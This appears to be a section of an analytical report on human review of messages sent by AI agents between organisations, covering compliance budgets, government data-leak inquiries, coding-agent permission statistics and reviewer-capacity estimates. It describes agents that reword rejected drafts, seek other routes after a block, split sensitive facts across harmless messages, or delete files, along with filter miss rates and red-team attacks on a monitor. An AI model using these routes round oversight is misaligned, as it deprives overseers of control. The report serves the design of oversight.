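When an order is held for review, the delay affects the purchasing manager at once. If the clerk then catches the sentence about 14 March, the benefit goes mostly to whoever is negotiating the price, and the manager may never hear that anything was at risk. Even a careful and loyal manager can start looking for a faster way to reach the supplier, such as an email from his phone.

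Going round the gate adds a term to the earlier formula. If *u* is the share of bad messages that senders take round the gate, then

share of bad messages stopped = (1 − *u*) × (1 − miss rate) × *d*

Suppose the manufacturer makes its reviews slower and more thorough, which raises the detection rate from 60% to 75%. If the extra delay leads senders to take a fifth of the bad messages round the gate, the gain disappears, because reviewers then catch 75% of the remaining 80%, which is 60% of all bad messages. Seeded tests would still show 75%, since they measure only detection at the gate.

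### The compliance budget

In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or didn't follow security policies. The main factors were the drawbacks and benefits to the employee personally, including those the employee only anticipated. They concluded that people will accept a limited amount of trouble, which they call a compliance budget, and comply less once they reach that limit. An organisation can influence the limit if it understands how its staff make these decisions, and it should use the budget where compliance matters most.

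If a manager's budget for waiting covers a whole day's work, the manager might wait patiently for the first review of the morning and go round the fifth, even though the fifth is no slower. Each false alarm that holds up a draft about bolt holes would then take up the clerk's reading time and also leave the manager less willing to wait for the pump order.

Seventeen interviews can show the reasons people give, but not how many minutes of delay a budget covers or how quickly compliance falls once it runs out. In *Comply or die is dead*, Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013) later analysed 126 employees' reasons for breaking policy and pointed to a perceived conflict between security and productive work. People may be inclined to blame a rule when explaining why they broke it, but official inquiries have found similar conflicts on classified networks, where breaking the rules can end a career.

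### When the approved route doesn't meet the need

After WikiLeaks released classified US military records in 2010, including 400,000 logs from the Iraq war, the US Department of Defense examined how its staff handled classified information. Two senior officials told the Senate that units in forward areas relied too much on removable media, such as CDs (Takai and Ferguson (2011), in *Joint Statement for the Record*). The department also had to consider users who needed to move data from SIPRNet, its Secret-level network, to coalition partners' networks or weapons platforms.

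A disc carried by hand doesn't pass through a guard, although a person may still inspect it. Takai and Ferguson don't say how many of these transfers a guard could have handled, so we can only infer that units used discs because they had no suitable guard. The leak was not a response to slow reviews, but the ability to copy data, which people needed for legitimate work, also let someone remove large amounts at once.

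The department disabled writing to removable media on most SIPRNet machines but kept it on about 12% for operational reasons. If there was one machine for every two of SIPRNet's 400,000 to 500,000 users, 12% would be 24,000 to 30,000 machines. The department put strict controls on them, such as designated kiosks that required two people. The current rule, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Classified Reproduction* (2026), still allows the exception. Writing is off by default, a senior official must approve each person who transfers data, and the security manager must keep a list of their names.

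Staff have also used commercial messaging apps for official business. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025) summarised seven earlier reports on the problem. When the COVID-19 pandemic sent staff home, some used unauthorised video-conferencing software and their own laptops and phones because parts of the department were unprepared. Others used outside apps because the apps appeared secure. The department's information office accepted that its approved tools still didn't fully meet military commands' need to share unclassified messages securely with coalition partners. The department had faced the same need fourteen years earlier, when it restricted discs.

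Better tools may not be enough to prevent bypass. A companion report from the DoD Office of Inspector General describes how the Secretary of Defense used a personal phone to send nonpublic operational information over the messaging app Signal about two to four hours before military strikes. A reviewer would find it hard to stop someone that senior from bypassing review. The inspectors recommended special training for political appointees, generals and other senior officials.

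These reports show that bypass happens but not how often. The inspectors asked for a department-wide assessment of the use of outside messaging systems, but the responsible office agreed only to a smaller one.

### Exceptions that grow

An organisation can also authorise the bypass. After a contractor took about 1.5 million sensitive documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2012 and 2013, the agency set out to reduce the number of its data transfer agents, who are permitted to move data on removable media. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) describes what followed.

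The NSA did not know how many transfer agents it had, because its manually kept list had become corrupted. In January 2014, the agency made all of them reapply. It then compared the number of requests with its old, unsupported estimate, called the difference a reduction and said the work was complete. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that the number of approved agents rose steadily over the next 12 months.

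An NSA official told the inspectors that the real purpose had been to identify and vet the transfer agents, not to reduce their number. The increase may also have reflected a growing workload, and the public version of the audit leaves out the figures. Still, even if an agency has a good reason for every approval, it can end up with far more agents than it needs if nobody withdraws old approvals. The inspectors recommended that the NSA periodically check how many transfer agents its work required.

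It may also be unclear who can grant an exception. The DoD's messaging policy allows staff to use outside apps only if the need is an emergency or otherwise critical, official channels are unavailable, impractical or unreliable, and the use serves a government mission. A 2023 memorandum gave the final decision to the department's chief information security officer, but the policy's March 2025 version left out that process and still allowed the heads of individual components to approve exceptions. The DoD Office of Inspector General reported that the information office acknowledged the confusion. Someone in a hurry could reasonably conclude that local approval was enough.

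According to the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), units had for years run their own "mission systems" outside the governance of the central IT department, citing the need for functionality and speed. An employee stole at least 180 gigabytes of data from one of these systems, a network used to develop hacking tools. The network had no effective controls on removable media and no monitoring of user activity. The agency learned of the theft a year later, when WikiLeaks announced that it had the tools.

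The network nevertheless met all the agency's requirements at the time. A manufacturer could create the same problem by giving its purchasing department a separate connection to the supplier because the main gate was too slow, and an auditor checking for broken rules would not detect it. The CIA task force accepted that separate systems often served a valid purpose, but warned that shortcuts and waivers could create unwarranted risk.

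Organisations can shorten the queue by loosening the filter, without opening another route. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency, includes controls that let authorised administrators switch filters on and off and change their word lists. Administrators need this power, for example to allow a newly approved type of file. But a manager who wants faster orders can also ask them to change the settings.

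None of these inquiries documents a case in which administrators loosened a guard's filter because senders complained. The expectation that this happens is based on the one-sided complaints described earlier. An organisation could check whether it happens by recording each change to the filter and the reason for it, then repeating its seeded tests.

### Standing permissions for coding agents

Bypass is easier to measure in coding agents, because the software records its users' settings. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing rule allowing shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 62% of users had used bypass mode, which turns off permission prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions began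 in bypass mode.

Many of the rules are broader than they look. Anthropic reports that 5% of the users it counted allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any use of an interpreter such as Python. Allowing an interpreter permits nearly everything, because it runs whatever program the agent writes. Nearly half of active users had therefore given the agent almost unrestricted permission if the percentages cover all active users, or about a quarter if they cover only users who had written a rule.

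The 62% includes anyone who clicked "don't ask again" even once, and some of the bypass sessions probably ran on isolated machines where the agent could do little damage. Anthropic published the figures in support of auto mode. Even so, the figures suggest that a log of approved prompts would leave out much of what these agents do.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, in which agents damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had a flaw that could let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to make an informed decision. Six reports had both problems. One of the uninformative prompts was a request to run a setup script by name. It looked routine, but approving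 it authorised whatever code the script contained.

Strict controls led people to turn them off, which contributed to some of the damage. One Cursor user disabled the tool's protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The 80 reports don't show how much automatic approval increases the risk, because nobody counted the sessions that went well. Their share of the collection, about 28%, isn't directly comparable with the 25% of Claude Code sessions that begin in bypass mode. The two figures cover different products and periods, and people are more likely to post about a disaster than about a session without problems. Most reports in the collection also had causes other than user review. Zhong and colleagues found that weaknesses in the software around the model contributed to 218 of them.

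*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so careless approval may be more common than they suggest.

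The interviews fit the idea of a compliance budget. One person said there is no point in using an agent if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said that if he had three hours left to deliver a piece of work, he would test the result and ship it without reading anything.

Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so software shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference. The same applies to a guard that learns from the clerk's decisions. If she approves 50 drafts without reading them at the end of a shift, the guard might start passing similar drafts automatically.

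After a refusal, an agent may also look for another way to finish its task, so blocking one route may not stop the content from getting out.

### When a standing permission is a sound decision

A standing permission avoids review of individual messages, but it can still result from careful review. The manager who gives the purchasing agent a ninety-day permission for a fixed order form can consider the question once, with time to consult the people handling the price talks. Without that permission, the clerk has to make nearly the same decision hundreds of times.

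The two-stage filter described earlier sends the clerk about 400 harmless messages and 83 bad ones. If half the harmless ones are routine orders that fit the fixed form, the permission saves her more than three hours of reading, at a minute per message. It also raises the share of bad messages in her queue from 17% to 29%, which may help her notice them.

People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users presumably reject some of those plans because of their quality, not their safety. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 81.3% of respondents were more likely to grant a permission with clear bounds, and 56.1% wanted finer control over what agents could do. But 22.4% refused blanket permissions and preferred to be asked each time.

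Writing good rules in advance is difficult. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Policies the participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to an automated reviewer. Participants had chosen "ask" for most of their rules, which sent the decisions back to them during the task, and they explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. The result is therefore a reason to be wary of vague policies more than of narrow permissions.

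A permission is narrow, rather than a blanket waiver, if the person granting it can say in advance what it will let out. With the fixed order form, the manager can roughly describe the worst case, which is an order that reveals an unusual quantity or an urgent date. He can't do that for free text, just as a programmer can't predict everything that a Python rule will permit. Naming a single supplier or program doesn't make a permission narrow if the content is unrestricted.

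A narrow permission also needs an end date and an owner. A NIST control reproduced in STIG Viewer's *External Telecommunications Services* requires an organisation to document why it needs each exception to its traffic rules and how long that need will last. The organisation must also review the exceptions and remove any that no longer serve an explicit need. For release review, the owner should understand what the content could reveal and should not be the person who gains most from faster messages. Anything outside the permission should still go to the clerk.

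Software can help people set such limits as they work. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that asks the user when an agent first tries to open a sensitive file. The answer can apply to every later attempt to open that file, whichever command the agent uses. On 112 routine tasks, agents using this system succeeded as often as they did under the usual controls and interrupted their users less. A guard could similarly tie a permission to a type of content and a recipient, so that the permission applied whichever tool the agent used to send the message.

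Anthropic makes a similar distinction in auto mode, which keeps users' narrow rules but suspends those broad enough to let the agent run any code. The broad rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode. The Cursor user's permission was also too broad. He needed the agent to delete only the duplicates, but the permission covered other files and was still in force after the clean-up.

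## What changes when AI agents write and read the messages

A manager can approve a fixed order form in advance because he knows what an order looks like. Advance approval is harder when the purchasing agent assigns work in ordinary prose, answers unexpected questions and bargains over the price. The clerk's job changes too, because she now reads messages that one program wrote for another.

### What agents send each other

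Agent2Agent, or A2A, is an open protocol that lets one company's agent delegate work to another's. Google published it in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, describes four kinds of object that it defines:

- An agent card is a public file that lists what an agent can do, how to reach it and how to log in.
- A task is a piece of work with an identifier, a history and a current state, such as "working" or "completed".
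- A message consists of parts, each of which can be free text, raw data, a web link or structured data.
- An artifact is what the task produces.

To buy 4,000 pumps, the manufacturer's agent would read the supplier's card and send a message asking for a quote. The supplier's agent would open a task and mark it as "working". If it needed to know the flange size, it would change the state to "input required" and wait for another message. When it finished, it would return the quote as an artifact. A completed task accepts no further messages, so to bargain over the quote, the manufacturer's agent would open a new task and reuse an identifier that links the two.

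A guard can easily check identifiers and states, and use them to gather all the messages in one exchange. But the protocol doesn't limit what an agent writes in free-text parts, so the sentence about 14 March could go into any of them. The two agents also can't see each other's tools, memory or plans. The clerk therefore knows which company will receive a message, but not what that company's agent will do with it.

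Holding a message for review can also break the exchange. By default, the sending agent keeps its call open until the task finishes or needs input. Ghumare considers this sensible for a five-second answer but bad for a 20-minute job, because the call may time out. A message held for 20 minutes could cause the same failure, unless developers set the sending agent to check back later.

Agents also make tool calls, which are requests to a program such as a database or a web browser. These often use a separate standard, the Model Context Protocol. If the supplier offered its stock database as a tool, the purchasing agent could search it for 4,000 pumps available before 14 March. That search would reveal about as much as the sentence in the draft order, and it would bypass a gate that covered only Agent2Agent messages.

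### How many messages a task takes

There appears to be no public count of the messages that agents send between organisations. According to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), more than 150 organisations support the A2A protocol and some use it in production, but these facts don't show how many messages their agents send.

The best message counts come from teams of agents working in one shared workspace. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) gave programming tasks to teams of Claude agents and logged every direct message. In one task, each agent received part of a specification, and the team had to piece it together. In another, each agent wrote one or more consecutive steps of a 16-step calculation.

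| Average messages per task | 2 agents | 4 agents | 8 agents | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided specification | 6.1 | 28.5 | 71.3 | not tested |
| Sixteen-step calculation | not tested | 21.4 | 47.0 | 46.8 |

The steep early growth comes mostly from agents contacting each other for the first time. A larger team has more pairs of agents, but each pair exchanges fewer messages. In the first task, an agent sent about three messages to each colleague in a team of two and 1.3 in a team of eight. Half of the eight agents had no part of the specification, and they sent 62% of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything. In the second task, the largest teams mostly addressed the whole team at once instead of writing to individuals. A reviewer would then have fewer texts to read, but each one released would reach more agents.

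These averages are only a rough guide. When Destefanis and Aste reran the first task with the same model and settings, the number of messages grew with team size at a noticeably different rate.

If the agents worked for different companies, only some of their messages would cross from one company to another. Suppose four of the eight agents in the first task belonged to the manufacturer and four to the supplier, and each wrote equally often to all the others. About 41 of the 71 messages would then cross between the companies, and about 20 of those would leave the manufacturer. Far fewer would probably cross if each company let only one agent write to the other company.

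Agents can also coordinate without messages. When Destefanis and Aste required teams of eight agents to coordinate through shared files, the amount of text in direct messages fell by more than 80% on the first task. If a manufacturer shared a folder with its supplier, it would need to review what its agents put there. Otherwise, much of the traffic could bypass the clerk without anyone intending it.

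The messages may also arrive in bursts. Lamagna, Cabellos and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Traffic Modelling of Multi-Agent Systems*, ran teams of four agents 500 times in each of three arrangements and timed their calls to a small language model. Agents that took turns made about 14 calls per task, several seconds apart. When all four wrote to each other at once, they made about 30 calls in half a minute, and 38% of the gaps between calls were shorter than a twentieth of a second. These figures are for model calls, not messages, but each round of discussion in the all-at-once arrangement begins with 12 messages sent together.

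The queue model used earlier assumes that messages arrive independently, but the timings that Lamagna and colleagues recorded did not fit that assumption in any of the three arrangements. If 12 drafts reach a clerk at once and she needs two minutes for each, the average draft takes 13 minutes to clear and the last takes 24, even if her queue was empty beforehand.

Figures on growth are even less direct, because they count visits to websites. Messages between companies' agents could be growing faster or more slowly. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company DataDome recorded a 41.5% rise in AI agent traffic in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, traffic would quadruple in a year. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that automated traffic makes up more than half of visits to the sites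 Cloudflare serves, and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part of that traffic. *AI Drives Surge in Bot and API Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) cites a figure from the internet company Akamai, a 300% increase in traffic from all kinds of bots in 2025. All three companies sell tools for managing such traffic.

### Senders that do not tire

When a reviewer holds an employee's email, the employee may phone the reviewer, drop the matter or go home. An AI agent can submit a reworded draft within seconds and keep submitting new ones. It doesn't need to be malicious to do this, because rewording a rejected message is a natural way to try to finish a task.

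An agent can get a bad message past a good reviewer by submitting new versions of it. If the clerk stops a bad message 75% of the time and judges each version independently, the chance that at least one gets past her is 58% with three versions and 76% with five. In practice she might recognise the second version and stop it at once, or she might assume that the agent has fixed the problem and approve it.

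Agents can look for another route when one fails. In an incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The filter in auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user for a decision. Nobody had refused the original upload, but an agent might respond to a refusal in the same way.

Anthropic limits how many blocked actions an agent can attempt. When the filter blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and prompts a person to step in. If nobody is available, the software ends the process.

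A guard could set a similar limit on rejected drafts. It would need to count them by task or recipient, because a count for each agent would restart whenever a different agent took over the work.

### Reading one message out of twenty

Agents that divide up a job have to condense what they know into messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as lossy compression, because each message leaves out some of what its sender knows. The receiving agent can fill some of the gaps from its own record of the exchange, which a reviewer who sees only the latest draft doesn't have.

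The clerk might get a draft that reads "Yes, the second option, but a week earlier." Whether it reveals anything sensitive depends on what the second option was and why the week matters. The FORSCOM guard let its Screener call up two screens of the preceding exchange. That would show only a small part of an exchange with 20 outgoing messages and their replies.

She could reread the exchange before each decision, but the reading time grows quickly. She reads one message for the first draft, two for the second, and so on, which makes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 readings for *n* outgoing messages. For 20 messages, that is 210 readings, or three and a half hours at a minute each, compared with 20 minutes for reading each draft once. Including the supplier's replies would roughly double both figures. If one clerk handled the whole exchange, she would remember much of it and could read far less, but no one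 else could review it quickly.

Software can get through long records more easily than a person can. The safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode's filter with artificial examples. Anthropic then strengthened the filter, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. If a model also summarised the exchange for the clerk, she would depend on it to include the one fact that makes a draft harmful, and a model able to identify that fact could have flagged the draft itself.

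Text can also carry meaning that no human reader can see, however much of the exchange she reads.

### When harmless messages add up

Suppose the clerk has learned to stop any message that mentions when the assembly line will run out of pumps. Early in March, the supplier's agent asks two practical questions, and the purchasing agent drafts an answer to each.

The first question is about packaging, and the purchasing agent replies that the plant installs 200 pumps a day, so pallets of 200 would be convenient. The second is about storage space, and the agent replies that the warehouse will contain 2,000 pumps on the evening of 4 March and has room for another 4,000.

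Each reply answers a reasonable question, and neither mentions a deadline. But 2,000 pumps at 200 a day last ten days, so the supplier now knows that the line stops after 14 March. If a third message explains that no other company's pump fits the mounting, the supplier also knows that the manufacturer can't buy elsewhere.

A clerk who read the two replies a day apart, with a hundred other drafts in between, could easily miss this. If two clerks each read one reply, neither would have the information to object. A seeded test that measures *d* with single bad messages would not reveal the problem either, because no single message here is bad. To test for it, an organisation would have to plant a set of messages and see whether anyone stopped it before it was complete.

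Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, warn of actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous". They recommend nested limits on what an agent can do, such as restricted network access, a maximum number of requests and a spending cap. Such limits work well when the damage grows with activity, as when an agent copies a customer database one record at a time. The limits would do little here, because the supplier needed only two short messages.

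Anthropic's filter evaluates combined effects in some cases. It treats a chain of linked commands as one action, and if an agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the filter evaluates the program. This works because the agent combines the parts inside a session that the filter can observe, whereas in the pump example the supplier combines them after both messages have left.

A guard could instead keep a record of what each recipient has learned. The manufacturer might list "daily use" and "stock on hand" as facts that no supplier may have together, and the guard would send the clerk any draft that would give a supplier the second fact. Somebody would have to think of the dangerous combinations in advance, and software would have to recognise the facts in prose. The guard would also have to treat all of each supplier's agents as one recipient, because they can share what they learn.

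### Formats that a machine can check

Engineers faced an earlier version of this problem when programs began to query each other over the web. Reed, Bryson and colleagues (2004), in *Security Guards for the Future Web*, studied how guards would have to change. They worked at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government.

They found that most web pages were too loosely structured for software to decide whether to release them, so a person had to read the content first, which delayed its release and created a bottleneck. They based this on an analysis of requirements and did not time any reviewers. For programs that exchanged data directly, they concluded that human review of the content had to be removed.

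They proposed replacing it with strict message formats. A schema would specify the fields a request or reply could contain and the values each field could take, and the guard would reject anything that did not fit. They warned that the schemas produced by ordinary programming tools were too loose for this, and that even a strict one might not be enough. A word search could help catch sensitive terms inside permitted fields.

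Reed and colleagues built a prototype around a service that returned the coordinates of a named place and the type of feature found there. The guard gave one user the full record, removed the feature type for a second and the coordinates for a third, and refused a fourth. This showed that one guard could apply different rules to different recipients. They did not set out to test whether recipients could combine their answers, but the second and third users could have reconstructed the full record that way, just as the supplier combined the two replies about pumps.

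Strict formats also take work to maintain. Each new service needed at least two message types, one for requests and one for replies, and the company that had developed the guard often had to add them. Almost every change to an application would require a change to its schema. A person would still have to read each free-text attachment before it reached the guard and digitally sign it for that particular message.

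Reed and colleagues also noted that a guard might have to judge a message by what came before it. It would then have to store earlier messages and keep track of the exchange, with a time limit so that its storage did not fill up. (A sender who waited until the limit had passed could presumably start again with no history.) They advised developers to avoid the problem by sending one complete purchase order instead of many small requests.

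For the pumps, that would mean putting the quantity, flange size, delivery date and packaging into one document. The order would wait at the gate once instead of five times. The clerk would also be more likely to notice a dangerous combination, because the daily use and the stock level would be on the same page.

Much of this advice suits agents. Orders, prices and delivery updates fit into fields, and a language model can turn a request in prose into a completed form, which was much harder for software in 2004. Agent2Agent messages can carry structured data, so a guard could accept only the structured parts and send any free text to a person for review.

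The advice is less useful when the reason for giving work to agents is that nobody can specify it in advance. A negotiation may depend on an unusual warranty term or an offer to share transport. If the form has no field for it, the agent can't propose it, and if the designers add a comments box, the guard has to judge prose again. Strict fields also don't prevent a recipient from combining permitted facts. A valid form could include both "daily use" and "stock on hand", which together indicate how long the stock will last.

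Forms may therefore remove most of the clerk's reading while leaving her the hardest messages. If nine messages in ten fit a form, she reads only a tenth of the traffic, but her workload returns to its old level once traffic grows tenfold.

An organisation might also be able to send fewer messages. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with several kinds of team in 260 configurations, all with the same computing budget. Teams did far better on some financial analysis and far worse on planning tasks with many dependent steps, but on average they performed about as well as single agents. The study did not involve separate companies, which can't simply merge their agents, but it suggests that a manufacturer should check whether a task benefits from a long exchange before paying people to review one.

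### What the person should approve

A reviewer can approve something larger than a single message. The unit of approval affects how much she reads and what can then be sent without further review.

| What the person approves | What she reads | What can then leave unread | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | One draft | Nothing | She has the most items to read and little context for each |
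| Delegation | The task that one agent gives another | Follow-up messages within the task | The work may change after she approves it |
| Plan | The steps an agent intends to take | Messages that carry out the steps | A message may reveal more than the plan mentions |
| Message format | The permitted fields and values | Every message that fits | Permitted facts may add up |
| Standing flow | The sender, recipient, purpose and end date | Everything in the flow | It may cover more than the manager foresaw |

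In a comparison of agent products, Wang and colleagues rate approval of individual actions as strong protection but a heavy burden on the user, since one coding task can trigger dozens of prompts. They rate boundaries, such as permitted directories, as moderate in both protection and burden, and warn that users tend to widen them and never narrow them again. Policies can protect well but are hard to write. In one system they cite, a language model that generated the rules missed nearly 30% of those needed.

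These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and the one for individual approval seems too favourable. They reason that it protects well because every sensitive action needs a person's consent. But asking for consent only gives someone a chance to refuse, and most of the testers in Anthropic's swapped-command study approved a clearly dangerous command.

Wang and colleagues also wrote that no product they surveyed relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Claude Code's auto mode now comes close, since a person steps in mainly after the model repeatedly blocks actions.

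### Checks when work changes hands

Delegation is a natural point for a check because an instruction can gain authority as it passes from one agent to another. In Claude Code, a main agent can give part of a job to a subagent, which receives the instruction as if a user had written it. A filter that monitored only the subagent would therefore classify the task as authorised, even if the user had never asked for it.

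Suppose the manager asks the purchasing agent for a quote, and the agent tells a subagent to give the supplier any information that would bring the delivery date forward. To the subagent, revealing the stock level would look like following instructions. At the handover, a filter can still compare the agent's instruction with the manager's original request and detect that the agent, not the manager, broadened it. Anthropic runs its filter at this point, and the filter can block the delegation.

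The filter runs again when the subagent returns its results, because a subagent with a harmless task may have read a web page containing an attacker's instructions. This time the filter examines everything the subagent did. If it finds a problem, it attaches a warning for the main agent but does not discard the results. Anthropic gives no separate error rates for the two checks, so it isn't clear how much either adds.

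The check made when a subagent returns its results comes too late to stop it from releasing information. If the subagent has already told the supplier about the stock level, a warning can only help the manufacturer limit the damage. Claude Code also checks a subagent's actions while it works, and a release gate would likewise have to cover every message a subagent sends out.

The second check would also be weaker between companies. Anthropic's filter can examine a subagent's full history because both agents run in the same system. The supplier's agent would show the manufacturer only its messages, the state of the task and the finished quote. If a malicious web page had influenced the supplier's agent, the manufacturer might have no record of it.

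### Why people reject more plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This does not show that they are better at detecting danger in plans. Anthropic says users scrutinise plans more often, which is plausible because a plan explains what the agent is trying to do and arrives before the work begins.

But part of the gap could come from bundling actions into plans. If a user has an independent 3% chance of objecting to each action, they will object to at least one action in 39% of 16-action plans. Real actions aren't independent and plans vary in length, but users could reach that rate without reading any step more carefully.

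When users also reject plans for poor quality, the overall rejection rate can hide how well they detect danger. Suppose 1% of plans are dangerous. A user who rejects every dangerous plan and 38.4% of the safe ones rejects 39% of plans overall, as does a user who approves every dangerous plan and rejects 39.4% of the safe ones.

The plan may not reveal the danger. The purchasing agent could propose to request a quote, agree a delivery date and place the order. The manager would be right to approve those steps, but the sentence about 14 March would appear only later, in a message agreeing the delivery date. Plan approval would protect the manufacturer only if the plan stated which facts the agent may disclose and the guard held any message that disclosed more.

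Anthropic's swapped-command study did not include an equivalent test for plans. An organisation could run one by adding a harmful disclosure to some otherwise sensible plans and asking reviewers to give a reason for each rejection. A rejection should count as a success only if the reviewer objects to the disclosure, because someone who rejects the plan for ordering the wrong flange may approve a corrected version that still contains the disclosure.

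## Estimating the traffic at which review stops being meaningful

A team of ten reviewers can make perhaps 500 careful decisions a day. That is enough to oversee an organisation that sends 500 messages a day if the team reads every message, or about 125,000 if it reads only those the two-stage filter flags. Both figures depend on a guess about how long a person's attention lasts, and even at these volumes the team may not stop most of the bad messages it reads.

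### What goes into the estimate

In the table, "measured" figures come from tests of people or software judging AI agents' actions, "borrowed" figures come from other kinds of review, and "assumed" figures were chosen for the example. Even the measured figures come from coding agents, because nobody appears to have published any for messages between organisations' agents.

| Input | Value | Status | Basis |
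|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 10 reviewers, 6 hours each | Assumed | A working day less breaks and other duties |
| Utilisation | 80% | Assumed | Enough slack to keep the queue short |
| Time per review | 2 minutes | Borrowed | A rough figure for one file at OpenSAFELY |
| Careful reviews per person per day | 50 | Assumed | Loosely, the late-session drop in the swapped-command study |
| Review share, *f*, without a filter | 100% | By definition | A person reads everything |
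| Review share, *f*, with a filter | 8.5% or 0.4% | Measured | One or both stages of the filter in auto mode |
| Miss rate | 17% | Measured | The same filter on 52 real cases |
| Detection rate, *d* | 17% | Measured | Testers early in a session |
| Detection rate, *d* | 90% | Assumed | A very good reviewer |

The two filtered review shares are slightly too low because they count only the harmless messages that the filter flags. If one message in a thousand is bad, including the bad messages raises the 0.4% share to about 0.48% and lowers the 125,000 figure to about 104,000. The simpler figures are accurate enough for a first estimate.

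OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, provides a second source for the review share. Codex works inside a sandbox, an isolated area where it can act freely, and needs approval for anything that reaches outside. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when a second model gives that approval in place of the user. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The second model approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

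Three in 10,000 is a review share of 0.03%, but that is too low an estimate for messages to another company. Those messages always leave the sandbox, so they are better compared with the 720 actions that also left it. The model denied about 1% of those actions, and a person saw about 0.4%. The 0.4% matches the figure for the filter in auto mode partly by chance, because the filter's figure counts only harmless actions that it flagged, while this one counts everything that reached a user.

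For the same reason, an organisation shouldn't count on another large reduction in approvals seen with coding agents. Sandboxing cut the number of approval prompts in Claude Code by 84%, according to figures that Wang and colleagues cite, by letting the agent work unsupervised where it could do little outside damage. A pump order, however, has to leave the sandbox to take effect.

### Two ceilings

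The first ceiling is the number of messages that reviewers have time to read:

messages per day = 60 × utilisation × reviewer-hours ÷ (*f* × minutes per review)

Ten people working six hours each provide 60 reviewer-hours. At 80% utilisation, they have 2,880 minutes for reading, enough for 1,440 two-minute reviews. The number of submissions multiplied by the time each one needs can't exceed the reviewers' time. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) applies the same constraint to patent offices, courts and scientific journals.

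The second is the number of messages that they can read with care:

messages per day = reviewers × careful reviews per person per day ÷ *f*

A team of ten can do 500 careful reviews a day if each person does 50. Dividing 500 by the share of messages that need review gives the daily traffic the team can cover.

| Review share | Messages a day by time | Messages a day by attention |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,440 | 500 |
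| 8.5% | about 16,900 | about 5,900 |
| 0.4% | 360,000 | 125,000 |

The lower of the two limits sets a reviewer's capacity, and on these inputs it is always the attention limit. Fifty reviews at two minutes each take an hour and 40 minutes, so a reviewer at her attention limit seems to have more than four hours a day to spare. Raising her quota to 144 would look to a manager like an easy gain in efficiency, and nothing in the log would look wrong, because a named person would still have approved every message.

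She could also spend the spare time on the same 50 messages. At 80% utilisation she has nearly six minutes for each, about what the State Department's reviewers would have needed to average per cable. If messages between agents take that long to judge, the two ceilings are the same and no longer conflict. Evidence from patent offices suggests that the extra time matters. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotion reduced the hours they had for each application. They searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, which were on average less likely to be valid.

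The figure of 50 is the weakest input. It rests on the drop after 50 prompts in the swapped-command study, which didn't cover a whole day of reviewing. If a break restores a reviewer's attention, she might manage several blocks of 50, and time would then become the limit. But the testers let most of the dangerous commands through even at the start, so keeping the number of reviews below 50 doesn't guarantee that they are careful.

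Management research has a similar idea, the span of control, which is the number of workers one manager can supervise. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies it to AI and treats the number of agents an expert can reliably oversee as an open question. That number probably depends on the goal and the field, so a limit found for pump orders might not hold for legal correspondence.

### Staffing three organisations

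The same arithmetic gives the number of people that an organisation needs for the traffic it has.

| Messages a day | Review share | Reviews a day | People needed by time | People needed by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 7 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 0.4% | 400 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 million | 0.4% | 40,000 | 278 | 800 |

A manufacturer that sends 1,000 messages a day could review all of them, but it would need 20 full-time reviewers, which would be expensive for a firm with so little traffic. With the filter, eight people can cover 100 times that traffic, but no one reads the bad messages that the filter passes.

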